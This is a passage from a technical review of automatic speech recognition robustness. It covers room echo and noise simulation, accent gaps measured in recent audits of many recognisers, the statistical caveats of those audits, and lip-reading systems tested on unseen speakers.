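| In a room, speech from 2 dB below to 6 dB above | 41.3% | 28.4–57.0% | 43.5% |

Recognisers with almost equal error rates close up differed by nearly 29 points in the worst condition. The smallest Whisper model, which was not among the 15, had an error rate of 137% there because it repeated phrases and output sentences nobody had spoken when there was little speech to transcribe.

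Echo alone does much less damage to a strong recogniser. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues added echo with an RT60 of one second to recordings of Americans reading prompts. The WER of Qwen3-ASR, whose decoder is a large language model, rose only from 4.7% to 5.0%. Noise as strong as the speech raised it to 7.4%. In Goswami's *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026), echo added 2.3 points to the WER of Whisper large-v3 and 15.5 points to that of the smallest Whisper model.

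### Training on simulated rooms

Recording speech in thousands of rooms would be expensive, so developers simulate it. They take a clean recording, convolve it with a room's impulse response, add noise at a random level and keep the original transcript. A few hundred rooms and a few hundred noises give tens of thousands of room-noise pairs.

The impulse responses can be measured or simulated. Simple simulators treat sound as rays that bounce off walls, which leaves out how it bends around furniture and resonates at low frequencies. Saini and colleagues used a more accurate method that simulates sound as waves below 2 kHz. They cite work in which training speech-cleanup systems on this kind of data cut the median WER on recordings from real rooms by up to 38% compared with training on simpler simulations.

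The team also checked its simulator against 44 impulse responses measured in one office. The average WER was 29.0% with the measured responses and 27.7% with the simulated ones, though the difference was as large as 12.7 points for some fragile recognisers. One office is a narrow test, and most of the team work for Treble Technologies, which sells the simulator.

A recogniser trained on many rooms and many noises can still fail on a new combination of the two. The log energy in a band is roughly

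log(|H|²|X|² + |N|²)

where the capitals are the spectra of h, x and n. The room and the noise are inside the same logarithm, so their effects cannot be corrected one at a time. For example, a network may learn in quiet rooms to discount an echo by the way it fades, but noise hides most of the fading. Random mixing covers many such pairs, but distance, movement and type of device each multiply the number of combinations.

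The formula also doesn't account for phones suppressing noise, compressing loud sounds and losing packets of data, or for people raising their voices in noisy places, which changes x.

### Do accent and noise add up or compound?

In the earlier two-by-two example, a new speaker and a new environment together raised the WER by more than the sum of their separate effects. The effects of an accent and noise may compound in the same way, or they may only add up.

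In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) tested recognisers for the voice assistant of NatWest, a British bank. Ninety people in quiet surroundings recorded questions about their spending, and the researchers then altered the recordings.

| Condition | Change to the recording | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 6.0% |
| Reverberation | echo with an RT60 of 0.3 to 0.8 seconds | 9.8% |
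| Noise | noise, music or babble, from 20 dB below the speech to 5 dB above it | 11.8% |
| Telephone | the narrow frequency range and compression of a phone line | 12.9% |
| Overlapping speech | other voices, 5 to 20 dB below the speaker | 20.0% |
| "Environment" | combined effects of devices and audio compression, with the speaker's voice made quieter | 28.6% |

The "environment" condition shows that several kinds of damage together can be very harmful. Haq and colleagues don't test each kind separately, so the condition doesn't show whether they compound.

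The study can't settle the question for accents either, because it reports the WER for each accent only as an average over all six conditions, and for each condition only as an average over accents. Across its 11 recogniser set-ups, the average WER was 15.8% for non-British speakers, 16.3% for southern English, 16.4% for Scottish and 17.3% for other British speakers. The acoustic conditions made a far larger difference. One set-up, Qwen3-ASR processing the audio in one-second pieces, did much worse on Scottish speech, with a WER of 22.2% compared with about 13% for the other groups. The same model's WER on Scottish speech was only 11.4% when it processed whole recordings.

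Small recognition errors can matter a lot to a bank's customers. Recognisers often wrote "sixteen" or "six" for "sixty", so the bank's assistant would report spending over the wrong number of days with no sign of a mistake.

Ginjala and colleagues did test accents under separate conditions, and in one result the effects of accent and noise seem to compound. When they added noise 10 dB below the speech, Qwen3-ASR's WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian ones. The gap grew from 3.2 to 7.4 points, whereas it would have stayed the same if the two effects simply added. Chance probably explains part of the increase, because noise is unlikely to have improved recognition of Canadian accents and this condition widened the model's accent gap the most out of the 12.

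Ginjala and colleagues usually found smaller differences between groups when the audio was severely damaged, but they measured difference as the highest WER divided by the lowest. That ratio can fall even if noise raises every group's WER by the same amount. If two groups start at 4% and 8% and noise adds 10 points to both, the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.3, although the gap is still 4 points.

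In *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) recorded three people discussing research papers on language technology, then played the recordings at 1.5 times normal speed or added white noise.

| Recogniser | Condition | Australian | Indian | Northern Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper API | Normal | 18.2% | 9.6% | 15.0% |
| Whisper API | Faster | 26.0% | 14.8% | 20.8% |
| Whisper API | Noise | 22.5% | 14.7% | 21.1% |
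| Phi-4 | Normal | 8.6% | 9.0% | 8.6% |
| Phi-4 | Faster | 20.8% | 16.2% | 23.0% |
| Phi-4 | Noise | 14.1% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| CrisperWhisper | Normal | 5.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| CrisperWhisper | Faster | 25.6% | 17.1% | 22.2% |
| CrisperWhisper | Noise | 10.9% | 9.5% | 27.7% |

The gap between the best and worst recognized accents widened in five of the six comparisons with normal speech. For CrisperWhisper, it grew from 1 point to 8.5 points with faster speech and 18.2 points with noise. But each accent is represented by one person, so the widening may reflect how fast or quietly each person talks rather than their accent. CrisperWhisper's results on normal speech also look better than they should, because the researchers made the reference transcripts by correcting its output.

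Jin, Srirag and Joshi conclude that speaking rate matters more than accent. Speed raised error rates more than noise did in most cases, but the comparison depends on how much of each they chose to add. They give the noise level as −10 dB without saying what it is relative to.

### New speech, new noise or new rooms

Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) used matched reference models to compare how much unfamiliar speech, noise and rooms each degrade speech enhancement, the removal of noise and echo. They trained four systems on either one or four collections each of speech, noise and room responses.

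New speech reduced performance more than new noises or rooms did. Even with four collections of each in training, Conv-TasNet improved quality 35% less on new speech than its reference model did. New noises reduced the improvement in signal-to-noise ratio by no more than 5% for three of the four systems, and new rooms had a similarly small effect. These gaps could never have closed completely, because the reference models had the advantage of specialising in a single collection.

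The next table gives the share of the improvement in predicted intelligibility that three of the systems lost when one, two or all three factors were new.

| System | Collections of each kind | One new factor | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-TasNet | 1 | 35% | 67% | 98% |
| Conv-TasNet | 4 | 16% | 31% | 42% |
| MANNER | 1 | 31% | 55% | 73% |
| MANNER | 4 | 13% | 23% | 28% |
| Small feedforward network | 1 | 23% | 39% | 49% |
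| Small feedforward network | 4 | 16% | 28% | 37% |

The combined loss was roughly the sum of the separate losses for Conv-TasNet, but less than the sum for the other two. When the networks were trained on one collection of each kind and everything in the test was new, the small network, the simplest of the four, improved intelligibility more than any of the newer designs.

Higher predicted intelligibility does not always mean a lower word error rate (WER). In *Too Good to Be True*, De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) ran noisy recordings through five enhancement systems. Predicted intelligibility rose from 56% to between 71% and 74%, but the share of words that human listeners got right fell from 85.6% to between 69.0% and 81.2%. For NVIDIA's Parakeet, it fell from 95.0% to between 73.4% and 89.8%. QuartzNet, a small CTC recogniser, did better on the enhanced speech. The likely reason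 is that large recognisers such as Parakeet had trained on plenty of noisy speech but not on speech distorted by enhancement. *Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition* (2026) mentions another common explanation, that enhancement removes quiet speech sounds along with the noise.

Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, found the same problem when they applied one widely used denoiser to recordings of mock medical consultations. The denoiser raised the error rate for all four recognisers in all ten conditions, by 1.1 to 46.6 points, even when the recordings had no added noise.

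The order that Gonzalez and colleagues found may not hold for today's recognisers. The 15 speakers in FFASR were almost certainly new to the recognisers, and 13 of them were non-native, yet the WER was only 4.4% close to the microphone. Rooms and noise raised it to as much as 41.3%. Without a matched reference model, nobody can tell how much of that increase comes from unfamiliar conditions and how much from speech that is hard to make out.

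### Real rooms and unknown microphones

The CHiME challenges test recognition with distant microphones in real rooms. *The CHiME-7 DASR Challenge* (2023) required a single system to transcribe dinner parties and interviews without information about how the microphones were arranged. CHiME-8 added office meetings. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results, using a version of WER that also penalises words attributed to the wrong speaker or placed at the wrong time.

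Even the best systems had error rates above 30% on the hardest recordings, which were of dinner parties where guests moved between rooms. Much of the difficulty was working out how many people were present and who was speaking when. The STCON team had the best CHiME-7 result on these recordings, but it had tuned its system to them so closely that the system counted too many speakers in two-person interviews. Its CHiME-8 system largely fixed this.

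Every team in the two challenges relied on guided source separation. This method takes an estimate of who speaks when and works out from the recording itself how to combine the microphones to isolate each person. It needs no training on rooms or microphone layouts, which may be why trained neural networks have not replaced it. Most teams also discarded the microphones whose sound energy varied least over time. Echo fills the gaps between sounds, so a microphone with little variation is probably far from the speaker.

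Handling several kinds of recording did not necessarily make a system less accurate. A separate CHiME-8 challenge covered only the office meetings and told teams which microphone array to expect. Two systems built for all four kinds of recording still finished among the top three on those meetings. But the teams knew all four kinds in advance and had sample recordings of each, so neither challenge tested a system on an unexpected setting.

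## Accent gaps in current systems

Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. All five made more errors on the Black speakers, with an average WER of 35% compared with 19% for the white speakers. Those systems are long out of date, but later audits have also run released systems on speech from several groups and compared the error rates.

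The study's Black speakers from one city, Rochester, had a WER comparable to that of its white speakers, as Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*. Race alone therefore could not explain the gap, so group labels should be interpreted with care.

### Rare accents and unseen accents

Most companies do not disclose their training data, so auditors of released systems can rarely tell whether an accent was absent from it or just rare. In a large collection, even a rare accent can amount to a lot of speech. If one thousandth of Whisper's 680,000 training hours were Scottish-accented speech, those 680 hours would be nearly seven times what the smaller accent-codebook models had for all their accents together.

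In *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) tested nine company systems on speech from the Netherlands and Flanders. Only one, from NVIDIA, has fully disclosed training data. It was trained on 621 hours of public Dutch recordings. Any Flemish speech in those recordings is there by chance, so Flemish is rare in the training data but not necessarily absent.

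For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained three recognisers on 690 hours of speech by native adults. Two used input features from Whisper or a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model, whose training data may have included non-native Dutch. The third used an ordinary spectrogram, so it is the only one we can be confident was not trained on non-native accents.

In most of the systems, limited proficiency in Dutch and severe speech impairment caused larger differences in WER than age, gender or region. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that ordinary training data cover regional and demographic variation well. That is plausible, but for eight of the nine company systems they inferred it from error rates, not from the training data. The non-native result does not isolate the effect of accent, because most of the non-native adults were near beginners, who may also hesitate and make grammatical mistakes.

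### Sixteen systems from 2021 to 2025

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether accent gaps close as models grow, as developers sometimes expect. They compared 16 systems from eight organisations, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech in 2021 to Meta's Omnilingual in November 2025. They drew eight datasets from four collections of accented English. In each, they measured the gap between a standard accent and the accent with the highest average WER. The standard was mainstream American English, except in a British and Irish collection, where it was southern British English.

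Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 points, between southern British and Irish speakers, to 26 points, between American and Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two datasets, the British and Irish collection (a rank correlation of −0.75 between release date and gap) and the read part of L2-ARCTIC (−0.60). Even in L2-ARCTIC, the system that did best on Vietnamese speakers had a gap of 10 points. In the British and Irish collection, the gap widened again in the most recent releases, and the last system's gap of 9.2 points matched the average for the whole period.

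The other six datasets do not show that the gap stayed the same. With 16 systems, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate decline. The eight results are also not independent, because four of the datasets share one group of speakers and two share another.

Metzger and colleagues also looked for reversals, where a later system does worse than an earlier one. For every such pair, they calculated

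increase = WER(later system) − WER(earlier system)

and then averaged the increases for each accent.

| Dataset | Standard accent | Worst-served accent |
|---|---|---|
| L2-ARCTIC, read | 3.9 points | 11.4 points (Vietnamese) |
| L2-ARCTIC, spontaneous | 7.5 points | 9.8 points (Korean) |
| Speech Accent Archive | 11.6 points | 11.7 points (Korean) |
| British and Irish collection | 8.4 points | 16.5 points (Irish) |
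| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | 2.5 points | 3.6 points (Vietnamese) |
| ALLSSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | 1.2 points | 3.8 points (Cantonese) |
| ALLSSTAR, hearing-test sentences, list 1 | 2.3 points | 11.8 points (Nkore) |
| ALLSSTAR, hearing-test sentences, list 2 | 2.7 points | 14.1 points (Nkore) |

The average increase was larger for the worst-served accent in all eight datasets, and the difference was significant in six. But this measure ignores improvements, so an accent whose WER is 40%, 20%, 30% and 10% over four releases has an average increase of 10 points, even though its WER fell by 30 points overall. High error rates can also rise or fall by more than low ones.

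The largest reversals came with Meta's MMS in 2023. Its WER for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was higher than that of Whisper large-v2, released a few months earlier, by 45 points on one list of hearing-test sentences and 65 points on the other. Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, and as a CTC recogniser it has no decoder to turn doubtful sounds into likely English words. One of its transcripts of a Korean speaker begins "please costella escr" where the speaker said "please call Stella. Ask her".

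NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen had an average WER of about 5% on the Open ASR Leaderboard, but its WER for Nkore speakers reading *The Little Prince* was 10.1 points higher than that of the older Whisper large-v2. For example, Canary-Qwen transcribed "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say", while Whisper transcribed it correctly.

Such comparisons show that newer systems can be less accurate than older ones on some accents. But Whisper users did not have to switch to MMS, which a different company built for a different purpose. A customer who always chose the most accurate system for their accent could have seen their error rate fall steadily while the average trend stayed flat.

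Metzger and colleagues blame the choice of tests. In the developers' own reports, only 12 of 61 English evaluations used datasets meant to represent several accents, while American English was always included. A developer who tests mainly on American speech will notice a decline there but may miss one elsewhere. The explanation is reasonable, but the audit does not test whether developers who check more accents have fewer reversals. Canary-Qwen's developers used three multi-accent datasets, and Nkore speakers still fared worse.

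### Measuring the gap by the worst accent

The error rate for the worst-served accent can reveal a problem that the average hides. If a system improves for speakers with American accents and stays the same for those with Vietnamese accents, its average improves even though speakers with Vietnamese accents gain nothing. But choosing the accent with the highest error rate also exaggerates the gap when each accent has few speakers, because that accent's group is more likely to include, by chance, people who are hard to recognise.

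ALLSSTAR has 102 non-native speakers with 21 first languages, or about five per language. Suppose all 21 accents were equally easy, with a standard deviation of 6 points between speakers, as in the earlier calculation of test size. The average for each accent would have a standard error of 6/√5, or 2.7 points. The highest of 21 such averages would typically be about 1.9 standard errors too high, so one accent would look 5 points worse than the rest by chance. With a standard deviation of 15 points, which Herron and colleagues consider reasonable, the gap would be 13 points.

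Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole 26-point gap, but it could explain much of it. Auditors could remove this bias by using half of the speakers to find the accent the system recognizes least accurately, then measuring that accent's gap on the other half.

Some of the standard groups also have little data. L2-ARCTIC has no spontaneous speech by Americans, so one member of the research team recorded a single sample to represent the American accent. In the British and Irish collection, all the Irish speakers are men, while half of the southern British recordings are of women.

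### New recordings of 14 accents

Metzger and colleagues chose datasets that the developers had not used for testing, but these are public and may still be in the training data. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) used new recordings instead. AppTek, a speech technology company, had 156 people act out unscripted calls between customers and agents. The collection has 128.6 hours of speech in 14 accents, with 10 to 16 speakers per accent. No one could have trained on these recordings before their release, but large training sets probably include most of the accents.

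Across 12 open models, the average WER was 6.2% for Australian speakers, 7.1% for General American, 10.1% for African American, 11.7% for British, 14.1% for Scottish, 14.6% for Chinese and 14.8% for Singaporean. Every model had its lowest WER on Australian speakers.

| Model | Average | Australian | Worst accent | Gap | Worst ÷ best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.3% | 4.7% | 11.1% (Scottish) | 6.4 points | 2.4 |
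| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 9.2% | 5.3% | 12.4% (Singaporean) | 7.1 points | 2.3 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 9.2% | 5.2% | 12.3% (Scottish) | 7.1 points | 2.4 |
| Parakeet v3 | 9.2% | 5.2% | 12.9% (Chinese) | 7.7 points | 2.5 |
| Parakeet v2 | 9.6% | 5.6% | 12.6% (Chinese) | 7.0 points | 2.3 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 10.0% | 5.4% | 14.3% (Singaporean) | 8.9 points | 2.6 |
| Canary-1B v2 | 11.2% | 6.6% | 14.9% (Singaporean) | 8.3 points | 2.3 |
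| Kyutai STT 2.6B | 11.3% | 5.9% | 16.5% (Singaporean) | 10.6 points | 2.8 |
| Granite 8B | 11.9% | 6.2% | 18.8% (Singaporean) | 12.6 points | 3.0 |
| Granite 2B | 13.3% | 6.4% | 19.1% (Singaporean) | 12.7 points | 3.0 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 20.1% (Chinese) | 12.0 points | 2.5 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 16.0% | 9.3% | 33.0% (Indian) | 23.7 points | 3.5 |

Every model made more than twice as many errors on its worst accent as on its best. Beck and colleagues report relative gaps of 26% for Canary-1B and 48% for Parakeet v3, but their error rates give 126% and 148%, so they seem to have left out the leading 1 in both figures.

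They also conclude from these two models that the relative gap is unrelated to average accuracy, but the full set of 12 suggests otherwise. The more accurate models generally had smaller gaps in percentage points and usually smaller ratios too, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 between average WER and the ratio. A large gap remained even in the best models.

Newer versions from the same developer did not always improve accuracy for every accent. From Whisper large-v2 to large-v3, WER fell from 11.0% to 9.9% for General American speakers and from 33.0% to 11.9% for Indian speakers, but rose from 14.3% to 18.4% for Mexican speakers and from 16.2% to 19.1% for South African speakers. Parakeet's update lowered WER from 6.2% to 5.5% for General American speakers and left it at 12.4% for Singaporean speakers.

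The Whisper figures depend partly on how the researchers split the calls. For these results, they used an automatic tool that cuts the audio at pauses. Averaged over all accents, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 15.0% with this tool, 10.7% when people marked the segments and 42.9% when the calls were cut every 30 seconds. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B stayed between 7.4% and 8.3% whatever the method. For a company choosing a recogniser, how well the system handles long recordings could matter more than its accent gap.

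### Commercial systems in 2026

Hume AI, a voice technology company, audited more commercial products. Its *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 systems on private recordings of English from online videos. Among the reported systems, the gap between native and non-native speakers ranged from 2.15 points for ElevenLabs Scribe v2 to 8.04 points for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro. The ten best systems had WERs of 4.4 to 7.0% on native speech and 6.6 to 13.0% on accents from countries where English is widely used as a second language, such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines.

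The accent test is small, with about an hour of speech in 230 clips, ten for each of 23 accents. At four words a second, that is roughly 600 words per accent. Google's Gemini assigned the accent labels, and human raters checked them. The raters also started from model-written transcripts, which may favour recognisers that transcribe speech in similar ways. Ayllon and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects a shortage of second-language English in training data rather than a flaw in the models' design, but they could not check this for the commercial systems.

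A much larger test contradicts some of these results. For *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected ten hours of spontaneous YouTube speech for each of six accents, mostly from recent videos to limit overlap with training data. The table shows the WER of some of the 15 systems tested.

| System | Indian | Singaporean | Filipino | Chinese | Japanese | Scottish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
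| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 7.0% | 12.4% | 10.8% | 14.6% | 21.5% | 24.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.9% | 14.0% | 13.7% | 17.3% | 17.6% | 27.2% |
| Google Chirp 3 | 8.1% | 16.6% | 12.0% | 16.8% | 18.7% | 31.3% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 11.8% | 18.8% | 20.1% | 18.7% | 25.6% | 36.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 33.0% | 14.3% | 13.0% | 17.4% | 21.5% | 28.2% |

Scottish English was the hardest accent for 12 of the 15 systems, although most Scots are native English speakers. Indian English was the easiest for every system except Azure, although it belongs to the group of accents that Ayllon and colleagues found hardest for many systems. Scribe was the best system on accents in Hume's test, but here it did worse than Whisper large-v3 on all six accents.

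A system made by Alibaba, where several of the researchers work, had the lowest WER on each accent. The models may be good, but the affiliation is a reason to seek independent confirmation. Tu and colleagues also write that a substantial gap remains between standard and accented English. Their test includes no standard accent, so it can measure differences among the six accents but not how accuracy on any of them compares with accuracy on General American.

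The same model can show very different accent gaps in two audits. In the AppTek calls, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had a WER of 10.3% for Indian speakers and 11.1% for Scottish speakers, a gap of 0.8 points. On the YouTube recordings, the gap was 17.3 points. Since the model and the accent labels are the same, most of this difference must come from the speakers, what they talked about, how they were recorded or how annotators transcribed them.

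Gaps between varieties of other languages can be even larger. On *GigaSpeechBench*, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus had a WER of 13.8% on Syrian Arabic and 51.3% on Moroccan Arabic. Alibaba's FunASR-Realtime had a CER of 6.1% on Cantonese and 43.2% on Gan, a group of dialects from southern China. These varieties differ in vocabulary and grammar as well as pronunciation. Some Chinese dialects also have no standard spelling, so a reasonable transcript may count as wrong.

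### Other differences between the groups

An audit compares groups that may differ in much more than accent. Herron and colleagues describe several ways this can mislead, starting with differences in what the groups say. If Scottish callers discuss insurance claims and American callers book restaurant tables, the Scots may have a higher WER because their words are harder to predict. Koenecke and colleagues checked for this by measuring how predictable each group's words were to a language model.

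Auditors can instead have every speaker read the same passage, as in the Speech Accent Archive. That makes pronunciation easier to isolate, but it removes dialect words and grammar, which cause errors in daily use. A shared passage is therefore better for studying voices alone than for measuring how well a system serves a community.

Recording quality can differ between groups in the same way. In Fair-Speech, a collection of smart-speaker commands recorded by 593 people in the United States, those from poorer backgrounds were more likely to have noisy recordings. Removing the noise makes the comparison cleaner, but people with old phones and noisy homes have to use recognisers in those conditions.

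Herron and colleagues used Fair-Speech to show how the make-up of a group can create a false pattern. In the raw data, men had about twice the WER of women, and people aged 31 to 45 did worse than every other age group, for no obvious reason. When Herron and colleagues compared only people who matched on every recorded characteristic except one, the overall differences by age and gender disappeared, but Black speakers still had higher error rates than average and white speakers lower ones.

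In Fair-Speech, speakers whose first languages are distant from English had lower error rates than native English speakers. Another possible explanation for this is that the native average combined groups with very different results. When Herron and colleagues divided the native speakers by ethnicity, only the Black speakers had higher error rates than the non-native groups.

Matching on many characteristics leaves few people in each group. To detect a difference of δ between two groups, each needs about

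n = 2(z_α + z_β)²σ² / δ²

speakers, where σ is the standard deviation between speakers. The two z values set how often the test may raise a false alarm and how often it should find a real difference. For a 10-point difference and a standard deviation of 15 points, Herron and colleagues arrive at about 35 speakers per group. Halving the difference to 5 points would quadruple this to about 140.

AppTek has 10 to 16 speakers per accent. If the standard deviation between speakers is only 6 points, ten speakers per group are enough to detect a difference of about 7.5 points, so the 7.7-point gap between General American and Singaporean speakers is probably real. The 0.9-point advantage of Australians over Americans could easily be chance. All 12 models show it, but they were all tested on the same ten Australians.

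Herron and colleagues also suggest removing speakers with extreme error rates, since one person can distort the average of a small group. That makes sense for estimating the effect of an accent, but it can hide the people a system serves worst. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) examines individual speakers. The system did worst on a man identified as Matthew, who often reduces or drops sounds and interrupts himself. He is an outlier, but his high error rate is expected given how he speaks. For another speaker, Jake, the system made mostly substitution errors, often caused by features of his accent such as a shortened "the". An average for their region would combine these two different problems.

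### Progress and the comparison with people

Recognisers have become much more accurate overall. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026) gives a WER of about 20 to 30% for the best systems of 2005 and about 4.4% for the best average on the current leaderboard, though these figures come from different tests. The best system now makes errors on about 2% of words in read speech and 5 to 12% in spontaneous speech.

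Diverse speakers have benefited from some of this progress. In the Dutch audit, Zhang and colleagues found that Google's newer systems did substantially better than the ones they had tested in June 2024, but that companies' updates did not always improve accuracy for diverse groups or narrow the differences between them.

Targeted training can help too. Together AI, a cloud computing company, studied failures on short phrases such as street names. Its researchers made a speech synthesiser pronounce English names with foreign sounds, for instance by placing "Washington" in a Spanish sentence. Fine-tuning the small Whisper-base model on fewer than 1,000 of these recordings improved its accuracy by 60% in relative terms, with the largest gains for people whose main language is not English.

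The most encouraging evidence comes from *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026), which compared recognisers with native Dutch listeners on speech by Dutch children, older Dutch adults and Flemish speakers. The recognisers performed about as well as the listeners, and in some cases better. Google Telephony, designed for phone calls, was the most accurate recogniser.

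Human listeners can serve a similar purpose to a matched reference model. If people also mishear a recording, the recogniser's errors on it may come from unclear speech rather than a lack of training on the accent. However, a recogniser that matches human accuracy may still treat groups unequally, because people also find some speakers harder to understand. Huisman and colleagues still found slight differences between listeners and recognisers related to age, regional accent and utterance length. They call the comparison preliminary. They also ran the recognisers on the full collection, not just the selected test recordings, and found that the choice of recordings affected how the systems compared with people.

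## Lip reading on unseen speakers

Video of a speaker's lips gives a recogniser a second source of information about speech, and background noise such as a running tap does not affect it. Video also helps distinguish some sounds that are easy to confuse by ear. For example, /m/ and /n/ sound alike, but the lips close only for /m/. Audio-visual speech recognition combines sound and video, while lip reading uses video alone.

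Suppose the recogniser has to choose between "meat" and "neat". Let a be the sound and v the video, and assume that they depend on each other only through the word. Bayes' rule then gives

p(meat | a, v) / p(neat | a, v) = [p(a | meat) / p(a | neat)] × [p(v | meat) / p(v | neat)] × [p(meat) / p(neat)]

If noise makes the sound fit "meat" and "neat" equally well, and the two words are equally common, the recogniser has to choose between them from the lips. But it learns how strongly lip movements favour one word over the other from the faces in its training data, and it may misread an unfamiliar face. If the sound favours "meat" by 4 to 1 and the recogniser misreads the face as favouring "neat" by 10 to 1, it will write "neat", although the sound alone would have given the right word.

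### From mouth video to text

*LipNet* (Assael, Shillingford and colleagues, 2016) introduced a neural network that turns lip video directly into whole sentences. Software first finds 68 points on the face in each frame, then uses them to bring the face into a standard position and cut out a colour image of the mouth, 100 pixels wide and 50 high. At 25 frames per second, that makes 375,000 numbers for each second of speech, compared with 8,000 in Whisper's spectrogram. Many of the numbers in the video depend on skin, teeth, facial hair and lighting, which differ from person to person even when the words are the same.

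LipNet has three layers of small filters that slide across each image and across neighbouring frames, so they can respond to movement as well as shape. Two recurrent layers then carry information in both directions along the sentence, and CTC produces the text. Some sounds, such as /p/, /b/ and /m/, look nearly the same on the lips, and Assael and colleagues found that almost all of LipNet's few errors were confusions between sounds that look alike.

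An audio-visual system also has an encoder for the sound. In the simplest kind of fusion, it joins the audio features a and the video features v for the same moment into one list. The next layer then computes

h = Wₐa + Wᵥv + b

where training sets the weights Wₐ and Wᵥ and the constants b. These stay the same for every speaker, so features from a misread face count as much as features from a familiar one unless later layers learn to discount them.

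### Seen and unseen faces on GRID

Much of the evidence on lip reading for unseen speakers comes from GRID, a collection in which 34 people each speak 1,000 six-word commands such as "set blue by A four please". The commands follow a fixed pattern and use only 51 different words. One person's video is missing, which leaves 33 usable speakers.

Assael and colleagues trained LipNet on two splits. One set aside 255 sentences from each person to test on seen speakers, and the other held out two men and two women to test on unseen speakers, leaving 29 people for training. After watching ten minutes of transcribed examples, three hearing-impaired lip-readers averaged a WER of 47.7% on the unseen speakers. LipNet made far fewer errors, but its error rate was more than twice as high on unseen speakers as on seen ones.

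*Landmark-Guided Cross-Speaker Lip Reading with Mutual Information Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the same four people to test a system designed for new speakers.

| | Seen speakers | Unseen speakers | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNet, 2016 | 4.80% | 11.40% | 6.60 points | 138% |
| Landmark-based system, 2024 | 1.83% | 10.21% | 8.38 points | 458% |

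The error rate fell by about 62% on seen speakers but only 10% on unseen ones, so both gaps widened. LipNet used a language model to select its output, however, and the newer system did not. Without the language model, LipNet's error rates were 5.6% and 13.6%, which makes the improvements 67% and 25% and the contrast smaller. Better results on unseen speakers also existed before 2024. Luo, Yang and Shan (2023), in *Learning Separable Hidden Unit Contributions for Speaker-Adaptive Lip-Reading*, list a 2021 system with a WER of 7.8%.

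Four people are too few to measure the gap precisely. *Speaker-adaptive Lip Reading with User-dependent Padding* (Kim, Kim and Ro, 2022) reports WERs of 17.0%, 9.0%, 10.3% and 8.1% for the four speakers individually, using a modified LipNet. With that much variation, the average has a standard error of about 2 points. The four may also be harder to lip-read than the rest of the group, and a comparison with a matched reference model could test this.

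### Landmarks in place of the whole mouth

Wu and colleagues tried to give their network less information about the speaker's appearance. Their system tracks 20 points along the outer and inner edges of the lips. It cuts out a 24-by-24-pixel grey patch around each point and follows it over neighbouring frames. It also calculates where the points lie relative to one another, and how their positions and the height and width of the mouth change between frames. A Conformer encoder and a Transformer decoder turn this information into text.

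The patches still show some skin and facial hair, so training includes a further step against speaker information. A branch of the network first learns to identify the speaker. Training then reduces the mutual information between that branch's features X and the encoder's speech features Y:

I(X; Y) = average of log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Mutual information is zero when one set of features provides no information about the other. It is too hard to calculate exactly for long lists of numbers, so the system minimises an estimated upper bound. The system also raises the mutual information between the early visual features and the encoder's output, which makes the encoder less likely to discard information needed to recognise the words.

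Each part helped a little on the four unseen speakers. The WER rose from 10.2% to 11.5% when ordinary mouth crops replaced the landmark patches, to 11.1% without the mutual information step, and to 10.9% without lip motion. As with adversarial training on voices, hiding the speaker's identity removed only a small part of the gap.

### Adapting to a new face

A short video of the new speaker helps much more. Kim and colleagues used such a video to adapt the network's padding, which is the set of values that fill the gap when an image filter extends past the edge of an image. These values are usually zeros. Kim and colleagues replaced them with numbers learned for each speaker and left all the network's weights unchanged. Deeper layers combine information from wider areas, so the numbers at the border gradually affect the whole image.

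| Transcribed video of the new speaker | Kim and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 9.6% |
| 1 minute | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| 3 minutes | 6.1% | 4.6% |
| 5 minutes | 5.7% | 3.6% |

Luo and colleagues' network extracts features of the speaker's appearance and uses them to strengthen some visual features in an early layer and weaken others in a later one. This is similar to LHUC, the scaling method used for voices. The network lowered the WER only from 10.6% to 9.6% when it had no transcribed video from the new speaker.

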